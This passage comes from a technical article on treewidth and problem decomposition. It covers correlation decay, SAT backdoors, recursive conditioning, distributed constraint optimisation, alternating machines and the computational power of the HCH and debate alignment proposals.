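| 3 | 24.2 and 24.1 | 10.9 and 10.8 |
| 100 | 17.6 and 17.6 | 17.4 and 17.4 |

Over a few hours, we can treat each room as if the other didn't exist. This predicts averages of 25 and 10 after three hours, which is wrong by less than a degree. Over longer periods we can't ignore the other room, but its average temperature is all we need to know about it. Simon and Ando called such systems *nearly decomposable*.

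Now suppose there are 100 rooms, and each cubicle has a faint link to every cubicle in the other rooms, with the weights of these links still adding up to 0.02. The graph of interactions is complete on 200 vertices, so its treewidth is 199. Deleting the faint links would reduce the treewidth to 1. But even with those links, the rooms are almost independent, and a worker responsible for one room would need only a rough summary of the rest.

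This reasoning gives approximate answers, so it suits temperatures better than strict constraints. A constraint that rules out only one combination in a million can still rule out the only solution.

### When distant variables stop mattering

In some probability models, the influence of one variable on another fades quickly with distance, which researchers call *correlation decay*. Suppose we pick an independent set uniformly at random from a graph with three edges at every vertex, and we want the probability that it contains a particular vertex. Suppose the 190 vertices within six steps of this vertex form a tree. The probability is highest if the 96 outermost vertices are all in the set and lowest if they are all out. Passing messages inwards from these two extremes gives about 0.28 and 0.22, so the answer lies between these values whatever the rest of the graph looks like.

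So an agent that sees only these 190 vertices can answer this question fairly well, even though it sees too little of the graph to divide it. The range narrows exponentially as the agent looks further out.

Dror Weitz turned this into an algorithm in 2006. It unrolls the graph into a tree of all paths from a vertex that never repeat a vertex, and stops at a depth proportional to $\log n$. Weitz proved that this approximates the number of independent sets to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time if no vertex has more than five edges. Allan Sly and others later proved that the same approximation is NP-hard with up to six edges per vertex. The boundary depends on how strongly neighbours influence each other, and expanders lie on both sides of it. Fading influence doesn't make every question easy, since finding a *largest* independent set is NP-hard even with three edges per vertex.

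*Loopy belief propagation* is a cruder method that relies on the same effect. It applies the message rules for trees to a graph with cycles, and each variable keeps updating its messages until they stop changing. Evidence can travel round a cycle and be mistakenly counted as new when it returns.

For example, three yes-or-no variables A, B and C might form a triangle in which each tends to agree with the other two. If the evidence about A favours yes by 2 to 1 and there is no evidence about B or C, the correct probability of yes for A is 0.67. Loopy belief propagation returns 0.71 when each factor gives agreement three times the weight of disagreement, and 0.87 when agreement has nine times the weight.

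So the method works best when cycles are long or interactions are weak. Decoders for many modern error-correcting codes use it successfully on sparse graphs with few short cycles. With short cycles and strong interactions, the messages may settle on an overconfident answer or never settle.

### A few troublesome variables

Sometimes every cycle in a graph passes through at least one of a few variables. A *cutset* is a set of variables whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. In the ten-edge example, removing B and D leaves the path C–A–G–F–E. With three colours, a solver can try all nine ways to colour B and D and solve the path each time, with messages that each involve only one variable.

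A problem with a small cutset also has small treewidth, because adding the cutset's $k$ variables to every bag of the remaining tree's decomposition gives a decomposition of width at most $k+1$. The advantage of using the cutset is that the solver needs far less memory.

A *backdoor* can do more, because assigning a variable can remove whole clauses. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman introduced backdoors in 2003 to help explain why practical SAT solvers do so well. Suppose the variables of a formula form a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, with one extra variable X. Every two horizontal neighbours P and Q have the clause "X or P or Q", and every two vertical neighbours have the clause "not X or P or Q". The treewidth is at least 1,000, even if we delete X from the graph. But setting X to true satisfies all the horizontal clauses and leaves each column as a separate path, while setting X to false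 satisfies all the vertical clauses and leaves each row as a separate path.

X is a *strong backdoor* to forests, because either value of X leaves a formula whose *incidence graph* has no cycles. This graph has a vertex for each variable and each clause, and an edge wherever a clause contains a variable. Given a strong backdoor of $k$ variables, a solver has at most $2^k$ easy formulas to solve. In a tree of agents, the top agent could assign X and have the two remaining problems divided in different ways.

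*Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Bilyk, Munduzbaev and colleagues, November 2026) shows that an algorithm can find a strong backdoor to forests of at most $k$ variables, or determine that none exists, in $2^{2^{O(k)}}$ times the length of the formula. This answered a question that had been open for more than a decade. The result excludes clauses that contain both a variable and its negation, but these are always true, so a solver can delete them first. The double exponential is hard to avoid, because replacing it with $2^{2^{o(k)}}$ would give a faster algorithm for 3-SAT than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

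Bilyk and colleagues also proved that the problem becomes W[1]-hard if the remaining formulas may have treewidth up to 2, or up to any larger fixed limit. Solving the formula is still fixed-parameter tractable, because Serge Gaspers and Stefan Szeider had already shown how to find a backdoor of at most $2^k$ variables whenever one of $k$ variables exists.

A *weak backdoor* is a set of variables with at least one assignment that leaves an easy formula with a solution. Finding one is intractable in general, even when the remaining formula's graph must be a forest. *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* (Dreier, Ganian and colleagues, 2026) gives a linear-time algorithm for formulas without large ladder-like patterns of variables and clauses, provided the backdoor size and the remaining treewidth are fixed.

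Backdoors can also lead to easy constraint types instead of easy graphs. For instance, assigning a few variables might leave only Horn clauses, even if the graph's treewidth remains high.

### Problems that stay hard on tree-like graphs

Small treewidth doesn't always make a graph problem easy. The *Bandwidth* problem is to number a graph's vertices from 1 to $n$ so that the largest difference between the numbers at the two ends of any edge is as small as possible. Michael Garey, Ronald Graham, David Johnson and Donald Knuth proved in 1978 that this is NP-hard even on trees with at most three edges at each vertex.

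In Bandwidth, no two vertices can have the same number. If we write it as a constraint satisfaction problem, every two variables therefore share a constraint, so the constraint graph is complete even when the input graph is a tree. Someone numbering one branch of the tree would have to report which numbers they had used to whoever numbers the rest.

*Steiner Forest* also has constraints that don't appear in the graph. The input includes a list of vertex pairs, and the task is to find a minimum-weight set of edges that connects the two members of every pair. Elisabeth Gassner proved in 2010 that this is NP-hard on graphs of treewidth 3. In the Steiner tree problem, all terminals must end up in one connected piece, so a message about three chosen separator vertices only has to distinguish the five ways to partition them. But in Steiner Forest, suppose 50 pairs have one member on each side of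 the separator. Each member on the near side could connect to any of the three separator vertices, and its partner must then reach the same one, so there are up to $3^{50}$ patterns.

If the treewidth stays small after we add an edge between the members of each pair, a version of Courcelle's theorem for optimization problems gives a fast algorithm. The difficulty comes from pairs that connect distant parts of the graph.

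In *list colouring*, each vertex has its own list of permitted colours. Constraints apply only between neighbours, so the constraint graph is the input graph, and dynamic programming takes polynomial time for each fixed treewidth $w$. But if the lists grow with the graph, the exponent of that polynomial grows with $w$. Michael Fellows and colleagues proved that list colouring is W[1]-hard with treewidth as the parameter.

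A reduction from the clique problem shows why. To look for $k$ people who are all friends, we create $k$ vertices, all joined to each other, and give each the full list of people as its colours. For every pair of people who aren't friends, say Ann and Dan, and every two of the $k$ vertices, we add a new vertex joined to both vertices, with the list {Ann, Dan}. The new vertex has no colour left exactly when its two neighbours have taken Ann and Dan. A valid colouring therefore exists exactly when there is a clique of size $k$.

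Each new vertex fits in a bag with the original $k$ vertices, so the treewidth is at most $k$, however many people there are. So no algorithm solves list colouring in time $f(w)$ times a fixed polynomial unless FPT = W[1].

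## The trade between memory and the number of calls

In dynamic programming, each part of a problem sends its parent a whole table of results at once. The agents in Christiano's thought experiment instead ask one question at a time. Both methods can use the same tree, but they need very different amounts of memory and time.

### Tables and questions

In the nine-edge colouring example, suppose one agent handles D, a second handles A, B and C, and a third handles E, F and G. If they use tables, then for each colour of D the second agent reports two ways to colour its vertices and the third reports four, so the agent for D gets the same total as before, 3 × (2 × 4) = 24 colourings.

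If they use questions, the agent for D picks red and asks the second agent how many ways there are to colour A, B and C if D is red. The second agent answers 2 and the third agent answers 4 for E, F and G, so the agent for D writes down 8, then does the same for green and blue. The total is again 24, but the agent for D only has to remember the current colour, one answer and a running total.

Memory reduces the amount of computation when the agents below also split their work. Suppose the third agent keeps E and F and leaves G to a fourth. When D is red, the third agent asks how many ways G can be coloured if F is green, then if F is blue. When D is green, it asks about red and blue, and when D is blue, about red and green. The fourth agent gets six questions, but only three are different, because G depends on F and not on D. Without memory, the fourth agent works out each answer twice.

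This repetition multiplies at every level. Take a problem with 1,024 yes-or-no variables and treewidth 5. Tables need about $n \cdot 2^{w+1} = 1{,}024 \times 64 = 65{,}536$ entries in total. To use questions, the top agent picks a balanced separator of at most $w+1 = 6$ variables, which leaves pieces with at most half of the variables each. It fixes the six variables in one of 64 ways, asks about each piece, and moves on to the next way. The pieces also have treewidth at most 5, so the agents who receive them can do the same. After about $\log_2 n = 10$ levels there is nothing left to split, and the number of cases is on the order of

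$$\left(2^{w+1}\right)^{\log_2 n} = 2^{(w+1)\log_2 n} = 2^{60}.$$

At a billion cases a second, this would take 36 years. This is a slight overestimate, because the smallest pieces have fewer than six variables left. In return, the agents between the top and the bottom of the tree together hold only about 60 fixed values at any moment.

The same expression equals $n^{w+1}$. So for any fixed treewidth, solving the problem without storing answers still takes polynomial time, and is far better than checking all $2^{1024}$ cases by brute force. But treewidth is now in the exponent of $n$, which fixed-parameter algorithms avoid.

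One advantage of questions over tables is that agents can skip cases that never arise. In the ten-edge example, the table for A and D had six entries for pairs of different colours, and the solver later discarded them all. An agent that starts with A, B, C and D finds that A and D always match, so it asks only about matching colours.

An agent can also choose the next split after seeing the effect of the values it has fixed. Bacchus, Dalmao and Pitassi (2014), in *Solving #SAT and Bayesian Inference with Backtracking Search*, proved that on some problems, a search that stores answers and chooses its next variable freely is exponentially faster than methods that follow a fixed decomposition.

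### Recursive conditioning

A solver with limited memory can store some answers and recompute the rest. *Any-Space Probabilistic Inference* (Darwiche, 2013) describes an algorithm that does this, called *recursive conditioning*. The algorithm divides a model's factors into two halves, fixes the values of the variables they share (the "conditioning" step), and solves each half in the same way. It then multiplies the two results and adds up the products over all values of the shared variables.

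Before solving a piece, the algorithm checks whether it has already stored the answer for the same values of the piece's *context*. The context is the set of the piece's variables that already have values from higher up. In the colouring example, the context of G's piece is F, so three stored answers are enough for all six questions.

If recursive conditioning stores no answers, it repeats the work on every call, taking $n \cdot 2^{O(w \log n)}$ steps and memory proportional to $n$. If it stores every answer, it solves each subproblem only once for each assignment of its context, and both time and memory are $n \cdot 2^{O(w)}$, as in dynamic programming. It can also run with any amount of memory in between, and Darwiche gives a formula for the average number of calls in each case.

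The formula implies that where the answers are stored matters a great deal. An example is an idealised tree with ten levels below the top, in which each agent above the bottom level fixes six yes-or-no variables and passes on two pieces. Every piece has a context of six variables.

| What the agents store | Stored answers | Questions to each agent at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $2^{60}$ |
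| A random half of each agent's answers | about 33,000 | about $2^{52}$ |
| All answers, but only at level five | 2,048 | $2^{36}$ |
| All answers at every level | about 65,000 | $2^{12}$ |

An agent at level five gets $64^5 = 2^{30}$ questions, but only 64 different ones. If it stores its answers, it questions the agents below it only when it gets a new question, so the repetition from the upper half of the tree never reaches them. Storing 2,048 answers halfway down therefore saves far more work than storing 33,000 at random.

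Even when it stores every answer it could reuse, recursive conditioning can need much less memory than other methods, because it stores answers for contexts instead of whole bags. It also stores nothing for a piece whose context contains its parent's context, because no question about that piece comes up twice. In *New Advances in Inference by Recursive Conditioning* (Allen and Darwiche, 2012), a network from genetic linkage analysis needed 132 MB with recursive conditioning but about 20 GB with variable elimination. The two methods used different decompositions, so not all of the saving comes from the algorithm.

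### Cutset conditioning

Cutset conditioning, which fixes enough variables to break every cycle, also needs little memory. It splits the problem into cases only once, at the top. *Conditioning Algorithms for Exact and Approximate Inference in Causal Networks* (2013) describes the result as a sum over all assignments of the cutset, and notes that computing each term separately repeats a lot of work.

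Suppose 100 triangles stand in a row, with a single edge joining each triangle to the next. The treewidth is 2, but a cutset needs a variable from every triangle, so with yes-or-no variables there are at least $2^{100}$ cases. Recursive conditioning can fix one variable near the middle to separate the two halves, then do the same to each half. It never has more than ten variables fixed at once, so there are at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases for any part of the row.

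Dechter and El Fattah (2001) treat tree clustering and cutset conditioning as two ends of a spectrum. To save memory, a solver can merge neighbouring bags that share a large separator, then use cutset conditioning inside the merged bag. In the nine-edge example, merging {A, B, C} with {B, C, D} removes the separator {B, C}. The largest message shrinks from nine entries to three, but the merged bag has four variables instead of three. Merging until only one bag is left gives ordinary cutset conditioning.

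### Why treedepth matters when memory is short

A solver that stores no answers still has to keep track of the variables it has fixed on the way to the current piece. If it fixes them one at a time and treats separate pieces independently, it follows the recursive division that defines treedepth. The largest number of variables fixed at once is therefore at least the graph's treedepth, and equals it for the best division. Pilipczuk and Wrochna (2015) show in *On space efficiency of algorithms working on structural decompositions of graphs* that, given a division of depth $t$, three-colouring takes $3^t$ steps times a polynomial in $n$, with memory proportional to only $t + \log n$.

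A path with a million vertices has treewidth 1 and treedepth 20. Colouring it with three colours using tables takes about nine million rows. Recursion without stored answers can lead to $3^{20}$ cases, about 3.5 billion, but the solver only has to store 20 colours and its place in the path. A star with a million vertices also has treewidth 1, but its treedepth is 2, so recursion takes hardly more work than tables.

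*Solving connectivity problems parameterized by treedepth in single-exponential time and polynomial space* (2020) shows that problems whose solution must be connected can also be solved quickly with little memory when the parameter is treedepth.

Pilipczuk and Wrochna credit Lokshtanov and others with a compromise for treewidth. If $n$ is at least $2^w$, the tables have polynomial size, so the solver uses them. If $n$ is smaller, the solver makes repeated calls instead, which takes $2^{O(w \log n)}$ steps. This is at most $2^{O(w^2)}$, because $\log_2 n$ is less than $w$. The solver therefore never needs more than polynomial memory, but the exponent in its running time rises from $w$ to $w^2$.

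Pilipczuk and Wrochna link the *longest common subsequence* problem to the question of whether an algorithm can use less memory while keeping the running time at $2^{O(w)}$. Given $k$ strings, such as DNA sequences, the problem is to find the longest sequence of letters that appears in all of them in the same order, possibly with gaps. The standard method takes about $n^k$ time and memory for strings of length $n$. They conjecture that no algorithm solves the problem in time $n^{f(k)}$ with memory $f(k)$ times a polynomial in $n$, for any computable function $f$.

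If the conjecture is true, no algorithm can three-colour every graph in $2^{O(w)}$ time with $2^{o(w)}$ memory, ignoring polynomial factors, even when given a path decomposition of width $w$. (As with the time bounds based on FPT ≠ W[1], this rules out computable savings.) Every path decomposition is also a tree decomposition, so the same limit applies to treewidth. If the conjecture is false, three-colouring has an algorithm that uses $2^{o(w)}$ memory, and the exponent of its running time grows only slightly faster than $w$. The conjecture doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis in October 2026 doesn't directly affect it.

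Eric Allender and colleagues had already found another reason to expect no easy improvement. A much better trade between time and memory at small treewidth would require a general way to improve on Savitch's theorem, a 1970 result about saving memory. The algorithm in its proof also uses recursive calls. To check whether a computation can get from one state to another, it tries every possible midpoint and checks each half separately.

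### Software agents that share constraints

Researchers have measured the same trade in software agents that each control a variable, such as the time of a meeting. Every constraint gives a value to each combination of choices, and the agents look for the combination with the highest total value.

*A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization*, by Petcu and Faltings, presents the algorithm DPOP. The agents first arrange themselves in a *pseudotree*, a tree in which any two agents who share a constraint lie on the same path down from the root. They then find the best solution by dynamic programming, sending tables up the tree and choices back down. With $n$ agents there are only $n-1$ tables, but the size of the largest is exponential in the width of the elimination order that the pseudotree gives, and this width is at least the treewidth.

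Earlier algorithms such as ADOPT searched by trying values and sending messages about each attempt. The work they require grows exponentially with the *depth* of the pseudotree. For a ring of 100 agents with three options each, the simplest pseudotree is a chain 100 agents deep. DPOP's largest table on this chain has nine entries, while a search could have to try $3^{100}$ cases. Shallower pseudotrees exist, but Petcu and Faltings note that the heuristics for finding them had not yet been adapted for agents working without central control.

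In one set of sensor problems, DPOP needed 30 messages where four versions of ADOPT needed between 255 and 1,898. Petcu and Faltings also tested DPOP on scheduling meetings in organisations, with eight possible time slots for each meeting:

| Agents | Meetings | Messages | Entries in the largest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 95 | 512 |
| 40 | 15 | 109 | 4,096 |
| 70 | 34 | 267 | about 32,000 |
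| 100 | 50 | 373 | about 256,000 |
| 200 | 101 | 610 | about 256,000 |

Going from 100 agents to 200 required more messages but no larger ones. The largest table grew from 512 entries to 4,096 with only ten more agents, because it had to cover one more variable with eight values.

Petcu and Faltings later combined tables with questions in *MB-DPOP* to limit the memory each agent needs. The user sets $k$, the largest number of variables a table may cover. Where the width is at most $k$, the agents use DPOP. In any region of greater width, they choose a set of variables to fix, and the agent at the top of the region tries every assignment of those variables. For each assignment, the agents below send tables that cover at most $k$ variables.

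*RMB-DPOP* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two algorithms on random problems with three values per variable and a time limit of 30 minutes. DPOP, with tables of at most nine variables, couldn't solve problems with more than 22 agents. MB-DPOP solved problems with 26 agents at $k = 3$ (at most 27 entries per table) and 30 agents at $k = 9$ (at most 19,683). With larger tables, fewer variables had to be fixed, so the agents exchanged fewer rounds of messages.

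Some of those rounds were unnecessary, for the same reason the agent for G had to answer the same question twice. In MB-DPOP, the agent at the top of a region fixes variables that matter to only one branch, but every branch recalculates its answer each time one of them changes. Chen and colleagues let each branch go through its own variables and reuse its last answer if nothing relevant has changed. They also chose the variables to fix more carefully. Their version solved more than 90% of denser problems with $k = 9$ within 15 minutes, while MB-DPOP solved less than 80%.

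### Planning with loosely coupled parts

Each agent in these experiments makes one choice per variable. In planning, a part of the problem may have to change many times, and other parts may depend on when it changes. In *Factored Planning*, Brafman and Domshlak (2006) studied how this affects the computation needed to divide a plan.

One example is a rocket that carries packages between two places and needs fuel for each flight. The variables are the rocket's position, whether it has fuel, and the location of each package. In the *causal graph*, two variables are neighbours if some action that changes one also changes the other or depends on its value. The rocket's position is a neighbour of every other variable, and no two of the others are neighbours. The graph is a star, so its treewidth is 1 however many packages there are.

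Brafman and Domshlak turn planning into a constraint satisfaction problem on this graph. Each variable's possible values are now entire *local plans*, which list the actions that change the variable and when they happen. Neighbouring local plans must be compatible, so a package's plan can include loading only when the rocket is there.

Let $\delta$ be the number of times the busiest variable has to change, in the plan that keeps this number smallest. If at most $a$ actions affect any variable, each one has up to about $(n\delta a)^\delta$ local plans, because each of its $\delta$ steps can be any of $a$ actions at any of $n\delta$ times. Dynamic programming with this many values takes about

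$$n \cdot (n \delta a)^{\delta(w+1)}$$

steps. The algorithm doesn't need to know $\delta$ in advance, because it tries local plans of length one, then two, and so on until some combination works.

If a fuelled rocket and all the packages start in the same place, the rocket can take everything in one flight. Each package changes twice, when it is loaded and unloaded, so $\delta = 2$ and the exponent is 4, even for a thousand packages. If the rocket can hold only one package at a time, adding a variable for whether it is full raises the treewidth only to 2. But delivering ten packages then takes 19 flights with refuelling in between, so the fuel variable changes 37 times and the exponent rises to 111. This worst-case bound can greatly overstate a problem's difficulty, since a person would see that the rocket only has to repeat the same trip. But a problem with small treewidth can still take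 a lot of computation to solve in parts if the parts have to coordinate many times.

Brafman and Domshlak also compared this bound with the guarantee for a standard method that plans for all the variables together. If the shortest plan takes $m$ time steps, the exponent for the standard method is roughly the smaller of $wm$ and $n$. Dividing the problem therefore gives a better guarantee when $w\delta$ is smaller than both, which requires a sparse causal graph and short local plans.

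A 2008 extension of the analysis covers teams of agents in which many of an agent's actions are private, meaning that they don't affect other agents. The exponent then depends on the treewidth of the graph of interactions between agents and on the largest number of actions involving others that any one agent has to commit to. The number of agents and the length of their private plans add only polynomial factors.

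## What a tree of agents with small memories can compute

Every method so far starts from a problem's graph and divides it among agents. We can also start from the agents and ask which problems a tree of them can solve if each has a small memory, whatever the graph looks like. This requires a definition of the agents that doesn't mention treewidth, and complexity theorists have had one since 1976.

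### Agents that guess and delegate

A *Turing machine* is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, according to fixed rules. An *alternating Turing machine* can also split into several copies of itself. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) describes it as a set of parallel processes that communicate only with their parent or their offspring. A process starts offspring, which work independently, report "accept" or "reject", and disappear. The parent combines their reports into its own.

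A process can branch in two ways. After an *existential* step, it accepts if at least one of its offspring does, which amounts to guessing the right option. After a *universal* step, it accepts only if all its offspring do, so it has delegated several subproblems. The *tree size* is the number of steps in a successful run, counting one option for each guess and every branch of each delegation.

Such a machine is a tree of agents in which each agent's context is its tape. Every agent can look up any part of the problem but can remember only what fits on its tape. Agents report only yes or no, but a parent that needs a longer answer can guess it and have its children check each part.

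Naming one of $n$ things takes about $\log_2 n$ bits (20 bits if there are a million things), so an agent with memory proportional to $\log n$ can remember a fixed number of names, however large the problem is.

To colour the nine-edge example, an agent guesses colours for B, C and D and checks that they differ. It then delegates two jobs. One agent has to find a colour for A that fits those of B and C. Another has to find colours for E and F that fit D's, then delegate G. A successful run needs only four agents, one per bag, and none of them builds a table or delegates the same job twice.

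### Trees of polynomial size

Suppose each agent has logarithmic memory and the whole tree has polynomial size. Walter Ruzzo proved in 1980 that such trees solve exactly the problems in the class *LOGCFL*. These are the problems that an ordinary machine with logarithmic memory can translate into recognising a context-free language, which is a set of strings defined by a grammar. For example, a grammar might have the rule that a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. An agent that has to decide whether words 1 to 20 form a sentence can guess that the noun phrase ends at word 6, then delegate words 1 to 6 to one agent and words 7 to 20 to another. Each agent needs to remember only two positions and a grammatical category.

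Database queries are a more useful example. A query is *acyclic* if its tables can be arranged in a tree so that the tables containing any given variable are connected, as a tree decomposition requires of its bags. In an example from *Hypertree Decompositions and Tractable Queries* (Gottlob, Leone and Scarcello, 1998), a query asking whether anyone is enrolled in a course taught by their own parent has no such tree. If the query instead asks whether any teacher has a child enrolled in any course, the tables form a tree with the table of parents in the middle.

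For that second query, the top agent guesses a row of the parent table, say Ann and her son Ben. It then asks one agent whether Ann teaches anything and another whether Ben is enrolled in anything. Each of these two agents guesses a row of its own table and checks it. If the tables have a million rows each, no agent has to remember more than a few 20-bit row numbers.

Gottlob, Leone and Scarcello also proved that evaluating acyclic queries is *complete* for LOGCFL, meaning that the problem is in LOGCFL and a machine with logarithmic memory can translate every other LOGCFL problem into it. *Complexity of Acyclic Conjunctive Queries* (2001) extends this result to queries of bounded treewidth and to acyclic constraint satisfaction problems. So polynomial-size trees of agents with logarithmic memory are exactly as powerful as dynamic programming on problems of some fixed treewidth, up to this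 kind of translation.

The translation matters because it can change the graph. For example, a 2-SAT formula has no solution exactly when, for some variable X, one chain of clauses leads from "X is true" to "X is false" and another leads back. An agent can guess X and delegate the two chains. An agent following a chain only has to remember its end and the current condition, so logarithmic memory is enough even if the formula's constraint graph is an expander. By a 1987 theorem of Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi, agents of this kind can also confirm that no such X exists. The translated problem has small treewidth even when the 2-SAT formula does not.

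Trees of such agents can also find a decomposition. For each fixed $k$, Gottlob and colleagues gave an alternating algorithm with logarithmic memory that checks whether a query has hypertree width at most $k$. The agent in charge of a region guesses up to $k$ tables whose variables break the region into pieces, then delegates each piece. The agent can describe a piece by naming the tables around it and one variable inside, so it never has to list the whole piece.

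### Memory and treewidth as the same resource

In LOGCFL, each agent's memory is a fixed multiple of $\log n$ bits. Bodlaender, Groenland and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Problems on Tree-structured Graphs*, let that multiple grow with a parameter $k$. Each agent has $f(k) \cdot \log n$ bits, and the tree has at most $f(k) \cdot n^{O(1)}$ steps. They named this class *XALP* and proved that several problems are complete for it when the parameter is treewidth. These include list colouring, which was already known to be W[1]-hard, and constraint satisfaction with constraints on pairs of variables and any number of values.

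These problems belong to XALP because an agent can guess the values of the variables in its bag, check them against its parent's, and delegate the bags below. With a million possible values per variable and treewidth 5, a bag's values take at most 6 × 20 = 120 bits.

For the other direction, Bodlaender and colleagues turn any tree of agents into a constraint problem of small treewidth:

1. Cut each agent's memory into blocks of $\log_2 n$ bits.
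2. Create one variable per block for every step in the tree. Its values are the possible contents of the block, along with the machine's internal state and its positions on the tapes.
3. Add constraints between consecutive steps, so that each memory follows from the previous one under the machine's rules. The first step must match the machine's start, and the last step on every branch must accept.

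A solution to this problem is a successful run of the agents. With $b$ blocks, a bag contains $2b$ variables, $b$ from one step and $b$ from the step before, so the treewidth is at most $2b-1$. If each agent has 60 bits of memory and $n$ is a million, there are three blocks and the treewidth is at most 5.

The tree of variables has to be drawn before it is known how a run will branch. Bodlaender and colleagues therefore show that the agents can always work in a tree of a standard shape. An agent guesses what some agent's memory will contain partway through the run and splits the job there. One new agent checks everything above that point, assuming that the rest will succeed, and another checks the rest. If a piece has two such assumptions, the agent splits it again where their branches meet, so that no agent has to remember more than one. Each round of splitting leaves pieces with at most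 two thirds of the steps, so a run of a million steps needs about 34 rounds.

So a limit on each agent's memory amounts to a limit on treewidth, provided the tree has polynomial size and we allow one problem to be translated into another. It doesn't matter whether the memory holds a few variables with many possible values or many variables with few. Bodlaender and colleagues proved that independent set is also XALP-complete when the treewidth is $k \log n$ and $k$ is the parameter. Each vertex takes one bit, so the 120 bits that described six variables with a million values each describe 120 vertices instead.

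A single agent with the same memory and a pile of notes can do the work of the whole tree. Whenever it would delegate two jobs, it puts a note of the second on the pile and does the first. It only needs to read the top note, and in a tree of the standard shape the height of the pile grows only in proportion to $\log n$, apart from a term that depends on $k$.

Without the pile, the agent can only work along a path, and the class becomes *XNLP*. List colouring is complete for XNLP when the parameter is pathwidth instead of treewidth. The Bandwidth problem, which involves numbering a graph's vertices along a line, is also XNLP-complete. *On a tree-based variant of bandwidth and forbidding simple topological minors* (2025) shows that the variant that arranges the vertices along a tree is XALP-complete.

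XALP-completeness is also a stronger result about list colouring than the earlier W[1]-hardness. *On the parameterized complexity of computing tree-partitions* (2022) points out that an XALP-complete problem is hard for every class in the hierarchy that starts with W[1]. If Pilipczuk and Wrochna's conjecture about memory is true, an ordinary algorithm that solves such a problem in $n^{f(k)}$ time also needs an amount of memory that is a power of $n$ whose exponent grows with $k$.

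### Trees of any size

If the tree can be any size, agents with logarithmic memory can solve every problem in P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms. Every polynomial-time computation has an equivalent circuit of polynomial size made of AND and OR gates, with any negations at the inputs. Suppose an agent has to confirm that a certain gate outputs 1. For an OR gate, the agent guesses which input is 1 and delegates checking it, and for an AND gate, it delegates checking both inputs. An agent that reaches an input to the circuit looks up its value. In a circuit with a million gates, each agent has to remember only the number of its gate, which takes 20 bits.

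This works for every circuit, including circuits whose graphs are expanders, but the tree can be enormous. For example, a circuit with 100 layers of two AND gates, in which each gate reads both gates in the layer below, has only 200 gates. But the number of agents doubles with each layer down, so the bottom layer needs $2^{99}$, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$. A single agent that could store 200 bits would compute the same output in 200 steps.

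Chandra and colleagues prove the result directly for Turing machines. The contents of one cell at step $t$ depend only on four neighbouring cells at step $t-1$. To confirm that a cell contains a certain symbol at step $t$, an agent guesses the four earlier symbols, checks that they would produce that symbol, and delegates the confirmation of each guess to another agent. Each agent only needs to remember the position, the step number and a few symbols. The tree can have on the order of $4^t$ agents.

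Agents with logarithmic memories can't solve problems outside P, even if their number is unlimited. A logarithmic memory has only polynomially many possible states, so an ordinary computer can list them all and work out which lead to acceptance. P is probably larger than LOGCFL, although nobody has proved it. If it is, small memories alone are not enough to tie a tree of agents to problems of small treewidth, and the number of agents must be limited too.

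### What the model assumes

Two features of alternating machines make them much stronger than any real tree of agents with the same memory. One is that their guesses are always right. In a list-colouring problem with treewidth 5 and 1,000 colours on every list, one guess for a bag replaces a search through up to $10^{18}$ combinations. Real agents have to do that search, either by building tables or by asking about one combination after another. The machine also guesses where to split the problem, which is often the hardest part for a person.

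The other feature is that the agents never make mistakes. If a million agents must all report success and each wrongly reports failure with probability one in a million, the tree gives the right answer only about 37% of the time. Searching makes false successes worse, because an existential step accepts any option reported as a success. If an agent tries all $10^{18}$ combinations and its assistants wrongly approve one in a billion, it receives about a billion false approvals. Repeating each check and taking a vote helps against random errors, but not when every copy of an agent makes the same mistake.

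### The computational power of HCH

In HCH, Hugh can consult copies of himself without limit, and each agent has far more than logarithmic memory. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger worked out which problems HCH could solve if each agent can do anything that takes polynomial time, not counting the time other copies take to answer. In *weak HCH*, questions and answers are ordinary text, so each agent can read and write only a polynomial amount.

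Hubinger first showed that weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only polynomial memory. Each person carries out one step of a Turing machine and passes the whole tape to the next person. A later proof extended this to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. There, the tape can be too long to pass on, so each person asks what a particular cell contains at a particular step, much as in the proof for P. The questions stay short because even step number $10^{100}$ has only 101 digits.

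*Strong HCH* lets people include pointers in their messages to texts of any length, of which they read only a small part. A Turing machine's tape can then be stored as a linked list. Each person follows a pointer to the current cell, changes it, and passes pointers to the next person. Strong HCH can therefore solve every decidable problem, meaning one that some program always answers in finite time.

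| Memory of each agent | Size of the tree | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Polynomial | LOGCFL |
| $f(k) \cdot \log n$ | $f(k) \cdot n^{O(1)}$ | XALP |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Any | P |
| $f(k) \cdot \log n$ | Any | XP, the problems solvable in $n^{f(k)}$ time |
| Polynomial, as in weak HCH | Any | EXP |

Debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, can solve any problem in PSPACE if both play perfectly. This matches another result of Chandra and colleagues, that alternating machines limited to polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

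Readers doubted that Hubinger's proofs reveal much about real systems. One argued that nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P, so no trained model would behave like the ideal in the proofs, and arguments for the ideal's safety might not apply to trained models. Hubinger largely agreed, and replied that developers need guarantees that still hold when a model falls short of the ideal. Another reader objected that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size, while people have fixed limits. A person can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that is in P. The same reader was unconvinced because the people in the proofs simulate Turing machines, and nobody expects such a system to work that way. Hubinger considered the proofs closer to analogies that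 help compare the proposals' theoretical power.

The proofs also provide little evidence about the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, because nearly all the extra power comes from the size of the tree. If weak HCH contains only polynomially many people, each working for polynomial time, one computer can do all their work in polynomial time, so weak HCH can solve only problems in P.

### Checking a few variables at a time

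The agents in these proofs can ask about gates, cells and step numbers, which are not variables of the original problem. A more limited agent checks whether the values of a few of the problem's own variables are consistent. For these agents, small treewidth is both sufficient and necessary.

The *k-consistency algorithm* works as follows:

1. List all assignments of at most $k+1$ variables that violate no constraint among those variables.
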